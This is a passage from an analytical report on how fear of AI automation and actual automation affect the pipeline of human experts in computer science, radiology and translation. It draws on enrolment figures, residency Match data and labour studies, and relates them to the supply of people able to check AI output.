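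When Eckhardt and Goldschlag compare 2024 with 2025 instead, their results are closer to Goldman's. Their estimate implies that degrees grew about 1.7 percentage points less for each 0.1 increase in exposure score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin of error runs from about 3.5 points less to no difference. With only 39 groups of degrees, a real but modest effect could easily miss statistical significance.

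Goldman's analysis links majors to occupations using data from 2022 to 2024, when AI may already have changed where graduates worked. Eckhardt and Goldschlag avoided this problem by using data from 2009 to 2019. Like enrolment records in general, Goldman's index also cannot separate the effect of students' fear of the future from the effect of the current job market.

A comparison with 2017 still helps in judging how many people will have a computing education, and by that measure the United States has far more than a decade ago.

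### Moves into AI degrees

Some students who avoid a computer science major are still studying computing. TechCrunch reports that MIT's major in AI and decision-making is now the second largest on campus, and that the University of South Florida enrolled more than 3,000 students in a new college of AI and cybersecurity. Holsapple similarly interprets the Clearinghouse's figures as a move towards programmes that combine technical skills with practical applications.

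Such moves can explain only part of the national decline. Four-year colleges lost about 54,000 computing undergraduates in autumn 2025. Data science and analytics had nearly 80,000 students in total, including graduate students, so enrolment there would have had to triple in one year to absorb the whole loss. AI majors may explain even less. The federal list of subjects has a code for artificial intelligence within computer and information sciences, so a student who changes from computer science to an AI major may still be counted in the Clearinghouse's computing total.

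How much these programmes contribute to the supply of expert overseers depends on what they teach. A full AI major normally includes programming, algorithms and probability, but may leave less time for operating systems, networks and security, where some of the most damaging software faults arise. Its graduates might be better at judging a machine-learning model and worse at finding a security hole in a payment system. Many of the new minors and required courses have a more modest aim. Hollingsworth describes an introduction to AI for students outside computer science at the University of Texas, an "AI fluency" requirement at Ohio State, and a minor at Virginia Commonwealth University that attracts students of psychology, biology and music. These courses may help a future psychologist notice a bad answer from a chatbot, but they will not enable anyone to review 40,000 lines of code.

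Non-majors who learn some programming could still help indirectly. A biologist who can program a little may spot a biological error in an AI-written analysis that a software engineer would miss. Teaching non-majors also keeps computer science teachers employed. Northwestern University's computer science department doubled its staff during the boom and now has fewer incoming majors. Its chair is still trying to hire three more professors because so many students from other subjects want its classes.

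### What the fall means for expertise

A drop of a fifth in student numbers will reduce the number of senior engineers by less than a fifth if the people now choosing other subjects are mostly those who would have dropped out or moved into other work. Even before the latest declines, computer science students were the least likely of those in the ten largest fields to stay in college. Of those who began a bachelor's degree in autumn 2024, 85.0% were still in college a year later, compared with 93.1% in engineering. Palazzo's model also implies that those who like the work most are the last to leave.

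The students who leave are not always the least committed. Women's share of computer science enrolment in CRA's departments rose from 20.7% in 2020 to 23.3% in 2024, but in 2025 the number of women enrolled fell by 6%, faster than total enrolment. Able students also have the most alternatives. Most computer science graduates go on to work in computing, so it would be unwise to assume that the missing students would have contributed little.

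The quality of the students who remain has become harder to measure. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analysed more than 500,000 grades at a large research university. In courses with more tasks that AI could do, such as writing and coding, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's release, and the increase was larger where homework counted for more. Students may have learned more with AI's help, but the link with homework suggests that AI did some of the graded work. In Education Next's *Higher Ed Has Withstood Past Innovative Shocks. AI Is Hitting Different*, Light says that students need to know how to do what AI does for them to assess its output. If some students no longer learn this (the never-skilling that Wu describes in radiology), the number of degrees will overstate the number of people able to check code.

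Smaller classes also mean fewer teaching jobs for students, who get good practice in finding faults when they mark other people's programs. At Washington University in St. Louis, one course had more than 90 teaching assistants in spring 2024 and 23 in spring 2026, according to Student Life's *Computer science major sees a decline in major enrollment* (2026). Part of this cut came about because the department had hired more assistants than it needed during the boom.

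Even so, the subject remains much larger than it was in 2015. The University of California still has nearly twice as many computer science majors as it had a decade ago. The average department had about 1,310 majors in CRA's 2025 survey and 721 in the National Academies' figures for 2015, although the two samples differ. If annual degrees eventually fall by a fifth from their 2024 level, in line with enrolment, American colleges will still award about 98,000 a year, three-quarters more than in 2014. Enrolment would have to keep shrinking at its autumn 2026 rate until about 2030 to return to its 2015 level.

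Even if it does, the resulting shortage of senior engineers would not appear until the late 2030s, because the record classes of the mid-2020s have already graduated. Whether those graduates gain the experience to become senior engineers now depends more on firms hiring them than on what eighteen-year-olds choose to study.

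## Radiology: student fears and residency records

Radiology is a better test than programming of how fear of automation affects career choice, because medical students heard that the job would disappear while hospitals were struggling to hire enough radiologists.

### Hinton's prediction and his advice

Hinton made his remark in 2016 at a machine-learning conference in Toronto. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most, and compared them to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that nobody on stage objected. Gans also found the argument compelling, since success at recognising images had set off the boom in AI.

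Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was well placed to predict that software would learn to diagnose from images. But the advice also depended on how many scans doctors would order, what the law would allow and what radiologists do besides reading images, and Hinton had no special knowledge of those. In 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Hinton clarified that he had meant only image analysis, and said that radiologists would work with AI in future. This makes his prediction easier to defend but not his advice, because radiologists who work with AI still have to be trained.

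### What medical students told researchers

The first large survey, reported by Gong, Nugent and colleagues in *Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Canadian Medical Students' Preference for Radiology Specialty*, collected 322 responses from all 17 Canadian medical schools in March 2018. It asked students to rank radiology among the specialties, then to rank it again as if AI were not a consideration. Ridley, in *Are medical students avoiding radiology because of AI?*, reports that the number who put it first rose from 70 to 84. So AI had put off 14 students, a sixth of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first.

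Kristin Reeder and Hwan Lee found nearly the same proportion in the United States. They surveyed 463 students at 32 medical schools between February and April 2020, and compared how students ranked radiology with and without the influence of AI. With AI's influence, the share who ranked it first fell from 21.4% to 17.7%, and the share who ranked it in their top three fell from 39.5% to 34.1%. The drop in first choices equals about one in six of the students who would have ranked radiology first, or fewer than one in twenty-five of all the students surveyed. Ridley opens *Fear of AI may be scaring medical students from radiology* by saying, incorrectly, that one in six US medical students had turned away from radiology.

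The results from the two countries agree, which is reassuring, but they rest on 14 students in Canada and about 17 in the United States. Sampling error alone could put the true share anywhere from roughly one in ten to one in four. The students were also guessing what they would have wanted in a world without AI, and many would not be applying for some time.

The British figure is much higher, but it is weaker evidence that AI is turning students away from radiology. *Attitudes and perceptions of UK medical students towards artificial intelligence and radiology* (Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) reports 484 responses from 19 of the 34 UK medical schools. About 49% agreed that AI made them less likely to consider a career in radiology, and 27% disagreed. But a student who never wanted to be a radiologist could easily agree with this statement. In *Western Australian medical students'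 attitudes towards artificial intelligence in healthcare*, 48 students explained their answers to a similar question, and 22 said they were not interested in radiology regardless of AI. Students who are interested may also become less keen without leaving. In *Are U.S. medical students avoiding radiology due to AI?*, Ridley reports on a US survey of more than 150 members of radiology interest groups. AI had made nearly half of them less enthusiastic, yet they still belonged to the groups.

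Among the 133 Canadian students who had radiology in their top three choices, 29% thought AI would replace radiologists in the foreseeable future, but 68% thought it would reduce the demand for them. These views are compatible, because a tool that makes each radiologist faster could leave fewer jobs even if it never works alone.

Some of this fear remains. According to a summary by the company RT Medical, a 2026 survey of 401 Canadian students and residents found that AI discouraged 33% of those interested in radiology and encouraged 13%. Students who believed that AI would reduce demand were half as likely to be interested in the specialty. RT Medical concludes that the belief alone is enough to redirect careers, but people with no interest in radiology may be more likely to believe that it has no future.

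### Applications before and after the prediction

Applications to radiology residencies reached a low before Hinton spoke in 2016, and then recovered. If a sixth of would-be radiologists were staying away, applications might have fallen after 2016 instead.

American medical students get their specialist training places through the Match, run by the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Applicants and programmes rank each other, and an algorithm pairs them each March. In 2015, 64 diagnostic radiology programmes failed to fill all their places, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology On The Increase* (2018). AuntMinnie's *Online forums rebound as interest in radiology heats up* reports that views of application threads on two student forums fell from 1.7 million in 2012–13 to 635,000 in 2014–15, then rose by more than 80% in a year.

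The likely cause was the job market. In Diagnostic Imaging, a student who had recently been through the Match blamed the recession, a fall in the use of imaging and the growth of remote reading services, which had all made jobs harder to find. The student estimated that interest in radiology lags the job market by about two years. In the equation for ΔE, this was a response to current openings (N), and it seems to have been larger than any effect of expectations about AI (F) in the next few years.

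Competition for radiology residency places increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after Hinton's remark, according to Futela, Malhotra and colleagues in *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*. It then eased at about the time of the Canadian and US surveys. Figures from the Association of Program Directors in Radiology (APDR) show 55 places per 100 applicants in 2018 and 64 in 2020, which implies that the number of applicants fell by about a tenth. The number of applicants then rose to a peak of 2,409 in the 2023 cycle, according to APDR's *ERAS Updates and Match Data* (2023).

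These swings do not disprove the surveys, because applications can rise while AI deters some students if something else attracts more. Health Imaging's *Are misconceptions about radiology deterring medical students from the specialty?* describes a survey from August 2023 in which 86% of the students interested in radiology named its work-life balance as a reason. The records show only that fear of AI did not outweigh everything else.

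### The decline since 2023

Applicants for the 2023 Match submitted most of their applications in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Every later group has been smaller. The table counts people who ranked at least one of the standard diagnostic radiology programmes, which begin after a year of general clinical work. The places also include interventional radiology, in which doctors use imaging to guide treatment, and the few posts reserved for physicians with some prior training. The applicant figures up to 2025 come from Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025), and the rest from programme-level figures in AuntMinnie (2026).

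| Match | Applicants | Places | Places filled | Filled places per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,014 | 1,356 | 1,354 | 67 |
| 2024 | 1,880 | 1,379 | 1,372 | 73 |
| 2025 | 1,759 | 1,451 | 1,425 | 81 |
| 2026 | 1,741 | 1,515 | 1,475 | 85 |

Over three years, the number of applicants fell by 14% while the number of new trainees rose by 9%. The 2026 total was a record. Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026) puts it at 1,478, up 5%, but that count excludes the posts reserved for physicians.

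Francis Deng, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins who analyses the Match, offered Radiology Business two explanations for the decline. One was that recent models able to handle both text and images had made the threat of AI more familiar to students. The other was that competition had left a third of applicants without a place in 2023, which would discourage weaker candidates and those who wanted radiology only as a backup. He expected applications to recover once students noticed that places had become easier to get.

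That prediction gives a rough way to distinguish the effect of competition from that of AI. By March 2025 the odds of matching had improved a great deal, and students applying that autumn could have known it. The number of applicants in 2026 still fell, though by only 1%. If competition were the whole explanation, we would expect at least a small recovery. But students may take more than one season to notice such a change, so this is weak evidence for an effect of AI. Students who apply in autumn 2026 and match in March 2027 will provide a better test.

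Application counts overstate the decline in students choosing radiology. The average diagnostic radiology programme received 947 applications in the 2023 cycle and 639 in the 2026 cycle, according to APDR, a fall of a third. The number of people applying fell by only 15.5%. Most of the fall in applications happened because applicants can now send a limited number of "signals" to the programmes they most want, so they apply to fewer programmes each.

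Radiology's latest decline was also not very different from the trend across specialties. APDR's figures for the autumn 2025 season show radiology applicants down 3.8%, slightly better than the 6% fall for all residency applicants. APDR counted applicants in early November, but a season runs until the end of May, according to AAMC's *ERAS Statistics*, so both figures probably omit late applicants. Radiology did slightly worse than average when measured against the Match, where the total number of applicants rose by 875 to 53,373, an increase of under 2%, according to AMA's *Largest Match Day on record* (2026).

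### Why fewer applicants have not meant fewer trainees

A residency programme needs money, teachers and enough scans for trainees to learn from, so the number of places changes slowly. As long as more acceptable people apply than there are places, the places set the intake:

T = min(P, A)

where T is the number of new trainees, P the number of places and A the number of acceptable applicants. When A is larger than P, losing an applicant shortens the queue and leaves T unchanged. If every applicant were acceptable, radiology could have lost 33% of its applicants in 2023 before a place went empty for lack of people.

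By 2026 that margin had fallen to 13%, with the surplus of applicants over places down from 658 to 226. More than a third of this drop came from new places, which programmes added partly because they were short of radiologists. The survey findings would therefore have different consequences now. If a further sixth of applicants had stayed away in 2023, there would still have been over 300 more applicants than places, whereas in 2026 there would have been about 64 fewer applicants than places.

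Some residency places go unfilled even when applicants outnumber places, because both applicants and programmes are selective. In 2023, diagnostic radiology had 50 places for every 100 people in the application system and filled them all. In 2025, it had 57 per 100 and 20 places went unfilled, rising to 30 in 2026. However, the number of unfilled places had reached 35 in 2020 and fallen to zero within three years. Other specialties have had larger swings. Psychiatry had 8 unfilled places in 2025 and 65 in 2026, according to NRMP (2026), and emergency medicine had 554 in 2023 but filled 98% of its places two years later. Programmes can also offer empty places to unmatched applicants in a second round during the same week, and Deng thought that radiology programmes had probably filled theirs this way without trouble.

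In the obsolescence-rent model, fear of automation raises pay by reducing the number of entrants. American radiology has had *more* entrants, so its high pay cannot be an obsolescence rent of that kind, at least so far. If AI deters students, it shortens the queue for residency places instead. Higher pay lengthens the queue, but the number of radiologists in training can't rise until hospitals create more places.

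Most residents go on to a fellowship in a narrower field such as brain or breast imaging, and this next stage of training has more places than applicants. NRMP's *2026 Radiology MRS Report* (2026) lists 912 fellowship places and 727 applicants who ranked one. Programmes filled 704 places and left 23% empty. The previous year was similar, with 928 places and 721 matches, according to NRMP's *2025 Radiology MRS Report* (2025). The number of applicants therefore limits the intake, so anything that deters residents from applying reduces the number of new subspecialists straight away.

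AI is unlikely to have caused this shortage by scaring students away from radiology, because most of the 2026 fellowship applicants chose the specialty in about 2021. Residents may be skipping the extra year of training to take well-paid jobs. Whatever its cause, the shortage matters for oversight because subspecialists are the obvious people to judge AI on difficult cases, and a decline in their number would not show up in a count of all radiologists.

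### Who fills the places

Fewer applicants per place could lower the quality of the intake even if every place is filled. Programmes turned away about a third of applicants in 2023 and only about 15% in 2026. Something similar seems to have happened in Switzerland, where firms signed as many apprentices as before but from a weaker group of applicants.

The mix of people entering American radiology residencies changed little up to 2025. Students from US medical schools that award the MD degree are the largest and most successful group of applicants. The number who applied fell from 1,175 in 2023 to 1,038 in 2025, but their success rate rose from 81% to 93%. About 950 of them therefore got a place in 2023 and about 965 in 2025, so the fall in applicants did not reduce the number who got in. Futela and colleagues report that this group's share of applicants grew slightly over a longer period,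 from 56% in 2020 to 59% in 2025.

Because 93% of MD applicants already succeed, a further fall in their number would soon mean fewer MD trainees, and programmes would have to fill more places from other groups. Programmes would have less choice, but their trainees would not necessarily be worse. Many graduates of foreign schools and of osteopathic schools, which award a different medical degree, are strong doctors, and nobody knows how well an applicant's ranking predicts skill at reading scans ten years later.

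Fear of AI may also change who applies. In the 2026 Canadian survey, AI discouraged some of the students interested in radiology and attracted others. If those who stay want to work with AI, they may be better prepared to oversee it. But those who leave may be the ones who think most critically about what AI can do, and radiology could lose people who would be useful for overseeing it. The surveys don't follow individuals into training, so they can't show which is happening.

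Any effect on patients will take years to appear. Most people who matched in March 2026 begin radiology training in 2027 and finish in 2031, or in 2032 with a fellowship.

### Pay and shortages a decade later

A medical student who took Hinton's advice gave up a well-paid career in a field with many vacancies. The average US radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In May 2026 one recruitment site listed 7,469 radiology vacancies, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The number of active radiologists had grown by about 10% in ten years, but case loads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. AI may have added to case loads by making scans cheaper and faster to produce.

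The programmes did not take the advice either. They increased their diagnostic radiology places from 1,099 in 2018 to 1,230 in 2025, by APDR's count. If they had cut places, the intake would have fallen despite the queue, because a fall in P directly reduces the intake in the formula above. The people who decide how many radiologists to train therefore have more influence over the future supply than anxious students do, at least while the queue lasts.

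Students may still be right to worry, despite the high pay. Someone choosing radiology in 2026 will earn most of their income after 2035, while today's vacancies reflect what AI could do, and was allowed to do, in the past few years.

### How far radiology is a guide to other fields

The essay *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that radiologists have protections that most workers lack, in response to commentators who often cite radiology as evidence that fears of automation are exaggerated. Hospitals cannot legally replace radiologists with software, would often have to pay for a physician anyway, and risk a lawsuit if the software makes a mistake. Medicare and Medicaid, the large US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes. Some malpractice insurers do not cover harm caused by AI.

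The essay also checked ten AI radiology products and found none that patients could legally use by themselves. Only one had its own billing code, and providers could charge for it only in combination with human work. The author asked a chatbot to pick the ten at random, so the sampling was not rigorous. The payment rule is stronger evidence because it applies however good the software is.

Radiologists also do much more than read images. Gans quotes the writer Deena Mousa, who says diagnosis takes up only about a third of their time. They spend the rest overseeing examinations, talking to other doctors and sometimes patients, teaching, and deciding which scans to do. On this view, software that reads images faster lets radiologists spend more time on this other work.

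That argument holds only up to a point. Suppose AI took over all the diagnosis, and radiologists' other work grew in line with the number of scans. Each scan would then take a third less of a radiologist's time, so the number of scans would have to rise by half to keep everyone busy. That would take about thirteen years if scans grew as fast as case loads did after 2018. Radiologists would therefore have enough work if AI took over diagnosis gradually, but not if it did so within five years.

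Gans nevertheless thinks radiology is an informative case. People expected AI to threaten radiologists' jobs first, so the profession's survival should make other workers more confident. This would follow if radiologists were at least as exposed as everyone else. They are exposed to the technology, but law and insurance protect them from its effects on employment. Programmers lack this protection, because a company can use AI-written code without a licensed engineer's signature. How well radiologists have done is therefore weak evidence about how programmers will do.

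The legal protection could also change. European regulators already allow Vara's software to close some normal screening examinations without a radiologist. If American insurers began to pay for such readings, demand for radiologists might fall quickly while several years' worth of trainees had yet to finish.

Radiology is close to a best case for the supply of overseers. The rule that a physician must do the final reading in effect makes expert oversight a legal requirement, which guarantees paid work for the people who provide it. Radiology programmes have also had more applicants than places, so they could lose hundreds of applicants without training fewer radiologists. A course with unfilled places, by contrast, loses a future expert with every student who is put off.

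## Translation: falling demand and shrinking courses

Translators lack the protections that radiologists have. Most clients can publish a machine translation without a translator's signature, and some language courses have had trouble filling their places for years. Translators have also been losing work to machines since about 2010, several years before Hinton's advice about radiology. Translation therefore offers more evidence than the other two professions on the effects of actual automation, but less on how people respond when they only expect it.

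### Google Translate and translators' jobs

Google launched its translation service in 2006 and released it as a mobile app in 2010. Llanos-Paredes and Carl Frey, who also co-wrote the 2013 automation forecasts, studied how translators and interpreters fared afterwards in 695 local labour markets across the United States. According to Frey's essay about the study, they compared regional interest in Google Translate with local employment. Translator employment grew more slowly where interest was higher.

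This comparison alone can't show that the app was the cause. A city with a growing immigrant population, for example, may search more for Google Translate and also hire more interpreters, which would hide some of the app's harm to employment. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that changes how much people use the app but has no other connection with translators' jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that some towns got fast mobile internet early because of where the masts happened to stand. People there would use the app more for reasons unrelated to the local market for translators, so the app would probably be the cause of any slower job growth in those towns. The method works only if the variable has no other connection with translators' jobs, which data can rarely prove. Llanos-Paredes and Frey also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where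 there should be none, and the negative relationship remained.

Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* reports the estimate as a 0.71% drop in the growth of translators' jobs for a slight rise in use of the app. Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would otherwise have been created between 2010 and 2023, or roughly 2,000 a year. The true number could well be higher, because many translators work for distant clients. If a company in Chicago starts using the app and stops paying a translator in Tucson, a comparison of local markets will not capture that lost work.

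The researchers also examined millions of job advertisements in other fields. Where people used machine translation more, employers asked less often for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese. The decline was smaller in IT and engineering. This finding may matter more to universities than the one about translators, because most language students never become translators and may choose a language for its use in business or health care.

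In *Not lost in translation*, a working paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz (2023) used online vacancies to map demand for language professionals in ten countries between 2015 and 2019. According to Lightcast's *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals*, the ten were Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. The paper considers how machines might complement translators as well as replace them, and it examines the skills that employers listed. A firm that replaces a traditional translator with one who can manage translation software still employs one translator, so Llanos-Paredes and Frey's job counts would not show the change, but vacancies might. However, vacancies are a poor measure of how many people have work. They rise when staff leave more often,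 they miss most freelance work, and the ones in this paper end three years before ChatGPT was released.

### Freelancers after 2016

The later improvements affected freelancers sooner than employees, and online marketplaces record freelancers' work almost day by day. When Google switched to neural networks in 2016–17, it upgraded language pairs at different times, so researchers could compare upgraded pairs with pairs not yet upgraded. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, found that the upgrade reduced the number of human translation jobs on one large marketplace. The 2025 review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* puts the fall at 13–20% for ordinary translations.

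*AI and Jobs* (2023) compared translators on an online platform with construction designers before and after ChatGPT's release. Translators' earnings from translation jobs fell by an average of 29.7% relative to the designers'. Translation also became a smaller share of the jobs they accepted, so some made up part of the loss with other work.

| Change in technology | Where researchers looked | Result |
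|---|---|---|
| Google Translate app, 2010 | 695 US local labour markets | About 28,000 fewer new jobs by 2023 |
| Google's neural upgrade, 2016–17 | One online marketplace | 13–20% fewer ordinary translation jobs |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | One online platform | 29.7% lower earnings from translation |
| ChatGPT, two years later | Several large marketplaces | Almost 50% fewer new projects |

The last figure comes from the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, which also covers employees. The number of translators and interpreters in the United States rose steeply until about 2010, then slowly, and has fallen markedly in the past five years. Their share of all employment is almost 20% below its peak. For the first time, their typical pay is consistently below the average for the whole economy. Mindplex seems to contradict this, reporting that translators' wages dipped after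 Google Translate appeared and later recovered. The two reports can both be true if translators' pay rose more slowly than other people's.

Fear of obsolescence alone would have pushed pay up by keeping people out of the profession. Falling pay looks more like what Cavounidis and colleagues' model predicts once the technology has arrived. The 2025 review cites research by Liu and colleagues in which the number of translation and writing jobs fell faster than the number of active freelancers after ChatGPT's release. Some people may also have stayed out of translation because they feared for its future. If so, pay fell less than it otherwise would have, though the difference can't be worked out from pay records.

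The volume of translation has not shrunk in the same way. In *Fostering MT Literacy and Reasserting the Value of Human Translators*, Perrine Schumacher cites an industry estimate that the world market for language services was worth $64.7 billion in 2022 and still growing. More text therefore needs checking while the profession that could check it is shrinking.

### Why language programmes are closing

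The Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, began teaching in 1955 and was a pioneer of translation and interpreting degrees in the Americas, according to Slator's *Middlebury University to Phase Out Graduate Programs in Monterey*. In August 2025 its owner, Middlebury College in Vermont, decided to end all in-person degrees there by June 2027. In *Middlebury to conclude graduate programs in Monterey, California*, the college's president, Ian Baucom, called this "absolutely a financial decision". He blamed fifteen years of fluctuating enrolment, a steep decline after the pandemic, and a 2024 recovery plan that missed its targets, and did not mention AI. VTDigger's *Middlebury College to shutter its satellite campus in California* (2025) reports that the college attributed $8.7 million of its $14.1 million deficit to low enrolment at Monterey.

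Machine translation could still be one reason enrolment fell. Google released its translation app in 2010, fifteen years before 2025, and the steep decline after the pandemic overlaps with the arrival of ChatGPT. But Middlebury also closed degrees in subjects that translation apps don't threaten, such as nonproliferation, and Baucom noted that residential graduate programmes were losing students nationwide. Visa policy may also have contributed, since more than 40% of the institute's students come from abroad, according to Soka University of America's *Apply to the Monterey Institute*.

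Soka, a university in southern California, is buying the campus and will revive some of the degrees in autumn 2027. Its choices show more about individual languages than the closure does. Soka University of America (2026) announced master's degrees in translation and in conference interpreting for Chinese and English only, and one in interpreting for Spanish and English. A degree for diplomats and executives accepts any language, but an employer has to pay. Soka announced no degree specifically in Japanese, although a 2024 event announcement on the Middlebury Institute's *How I Got Hired* page refers to three Japanese master's programmes. Soka has since merged the Chinese degrees into one with optional specialisms. It also kept the degree in translation and localization management, which trains people to run projects that adapt software, websites and other products for foreign markets. Machines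 do much of the translation in these projects.

British universities are cutting languages as well. *Three UK universities announced language course closures in 2026* (Cox, 2026) reports that one of the three, Edinburgh, is scrapping 90 programmes in total. The university says that one in five of the degrees it is dropping had no students, so closing those removes no future experts (*Edinburgh course cuts ‘abandoning Scottish culture and students’*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Nottingham is closing its music department along with languages (*Nottingham confirms course closures with hundreds of jobs affected*, Times Higher Education, 2026). British universities also dropped more than 300 social science programmes in a year, and critics complain that universities look only at enrolment numbers (*Specialist master’s ‘main victims’ of course-cutting spree*, Times Higher Education, 2026). Cuts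 this broad suggest that a shortage of money explains much of the cuts to languages in Britain.

The connection with AI is more explicit in China. *University programmes are disappearing as new AI-focused courses emerge* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes universities cutting degrees in translation, photography and design and steering students towards AI, robotics and semiconductors. *Will AI kill English classes?* (Peng, 2026) reports that one Chinese university will replace English lessons with courses in intercultural communication, because translation tools now overcome the language barrier. This is the clearest example so far of a teaching institution dropping a skill, though it may not be purely a response to expected automation, since the tools already exist. The cuts to translation degrees may also reflect national demand for chip engineers as much as doubts about translators.

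In Israel, Bar-Ilan University is closing its well-known translation department. *אפקט ה-AI* ("The AI effect"), an article in the newspaper Globes (וינרב, 2026), presents this as the first of many closures that AI will cause. The university may explain the closure differently. Neither account would be neutral, because a newspaper gets a better story by blaming AI, and a university that still has students to teach has good reason not to call their subject obsolete.

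Whatever the cause of falling enrolment, a language course can close altogether if it lacks the surplus of applicants that radiology has. The university stops offering places once the course becomes smaller than it is willing to fund. A few more students choosing something else can therefore end the country's whole yearly intake in that language.

### Separating expectation from lost work

Translators' current jobs (N in the equation for ΔE) worsened with each new system from 2010 onwards, and each system gave people new reason to expect worse (F). Unlike radiology, translation has no recent period when students were worried but the work was still intact. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* says that for translators the threat "stopped being a theoretical question years ago".

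It isn't obvious which N a student sees, because official projections can make a career look safe when freelancers are already losing work. In June 2024 Michigan Public reported that American jobs for translators and interpreters still seemed to be growing, and that official forecasters expected about 4% more over a decade. Freelancers' earnings had already fallen sharply by then, and Frey cites a survey from that year in which over 75% of translators feared that generative AI would hurt their incomes.

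The Swiss search records show that expecting automation can deter people from language-heavy occupations within weeks. To find out how much of the decline in language courses this explains, researchers would need application numbers for each language and year, matched with translators' earnings in that language. If applications for Portuguese fall only after Portuguese translators have lost work, students are probably reacting to the job market. If applications fall for every language at once after a much-publicised AI release, including languages that machines still translate badly and whose translators still earn well, the expectation of automation is the better explanation. Researchers could run a similar test on past applicants using Google's staggered translation upgrade of 2016–17.

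Interpreters can also be compared with translators. Machines learned to translate text before they could follow a conversation, so for some years interpreters probably had more secure work than translators but saw the same news about automation. If applications to interpreting courses fell while interpreters' pay held up, that would resemble the evidence from radiology. Official American statistics combine the two occupations, which hides any difference between them. Course closures can't substitute for these data, because nobody can apply to a course that has closed, so the record of applications ends there.

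### What it takes to check a translation

Much of the remaining work is machine translation post-editing, in which an agency runs a text through a machine and pays a translator to correct the result. The post-editor reads each sentence in both languages, decides whether to keep, repair or retranslate it, and makes sure names and technical terms are consistent. For a contract or a drug leaflet, the post-editor also has to know the relevant law or medicine.

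Schumacher cites Loock and Léchauguette, who found that machine output usually contains both fluency errors and accuracy errors. Anyone who knows the language can notice a fluency error because the text reads badly, but an accuracy error changes the meaning and may leave a sentence that still reads well. For example, a German leaflet might tell patients not to take the tablets before eating ("Die Tabletten nicht vor dem Essen einnehmen"). If the machine drops "nicht" and produces "Take the tablets before meals", an English reader has no reason to doubt it. The same reader can't see that a paragraph is missing, a number has changed or a polite request has become an order. Better systems make fewer mistakes of every kind, but as their fluency improves, the remaining mistakes are harder to spot without the original.

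A reader who knows only English could check the translation by having a second system translate the German again, and the two English versions would differ on the tablets. This check misses mistakes that both systems make, and when the versions differ, someone still has to decide which is right.

Some translation errors depend on who will read the text. *Traducción automática y variación lingüística del español* tested DeepL, Google Translate and ChatGPT in April 2025 on English reports about technology, clothing and food, subjects where everyday Spanish words differ between countries. The tools offered only one option each time. A checker who knows only one variety of Spanish could easily approve a word that is correct in Madrid but puzzling in Buenos Aires.

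Post-editing pays badly for this level of skill. One subtitle translator told the Financial Times that an agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. He would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same hourly pay. Another translator, Mark Rawson, said that a thorough check is two or three times harder than translating, because he has to question both texts at once. The pay therefore rewards translators who read the machine's version and glance at the original only when something sounds wrong, the method least likely to catch a missing "nicht".

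Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse such work, and that less skilled people are taking it on. The Financial Times calls this de-skilling, but it differs from the loss of skill through lack of practice that the colonoscopy study measured, because these translators still have their skills and have stopped selling them. The evidence comes from interviews, so nobody knows how common this is. Some companies have also begun to skip the human check because they are satisfied with the machine's work. They may be right to do so, particularly for text where errors do little harm. But a company without a translator would not learn of most accuracy errors unless a customer complained.

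Translation courses have started to teach students how to use and check machine translation. Schumacher describes a movement to teach "MT literacy", which covers how machine translation works, when to use it, and how to judge and correct it. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) argues that employment looks quite healthy on the technological side of the language industry, and that people who understand these systems have an advantage. A smaller profession could therefore still contain good checkers if graduates who learn to post-edit also learn to translate well enough to notice the machine's errors.

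### Languages with few trained speakers

Machine translation systems are trained on human translations, and some languages have far fewer than others. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (2021) found that the attention researchers gave to languages did not match the number of people who would benefit. For some pairs, such as Greek to Chinese, there were no published results, and the best expected route was to translate through English. If each step preserves the meaning of 95% of sentences and the errors are independent, about 90% keep their meaning through both steps. Systems have improved a great deal since 2021, but checking a translation from Greek into Chinese still requires one of the few people who read both languages.

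Courses in such languages are also small, so they are among the first to fall below a university's minimum size. A country may need the same few graduates to correct machine output, produce new training data and teach the next class. If it lost a quarter of its French translators, it would still have many left to check French, but if it had only a dozen trained translators of some other language, losing the same share could leave nobody who also knows medicine or law.

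Poor translations can then damage the language itself. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* warns that some communities depend on translated text much more than others, and that their languages could become poorer if machines produce their important texts. Schumacher describes a mild version of this even in French, where machine output uses some features of the language more or less often than French writers do. French has a huge stock of original writing to offset this. In a language with little original published writing, machine output could become a large part of what people read and what the next system is trained on.

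Some people can check translations without having taken a university course, because migrants and their children often speak both a small language and the national one fluently. Soka's Chinese and Spanish degrees require native or near-native command of both languages from the start, so they train people who are already bilingual. If such a course closes, a hospital can still find a nurse or a patient's cousin who would notice that a leaflet gives the wrong instruction about meals. It will have more trouble finding someone to check a consent form for surgery, which requires knowing the legal and medical terms in both languages. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) points out that people already often use machine translation where no professional translator is present.

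## Employers' decisions about junior jobs and training places

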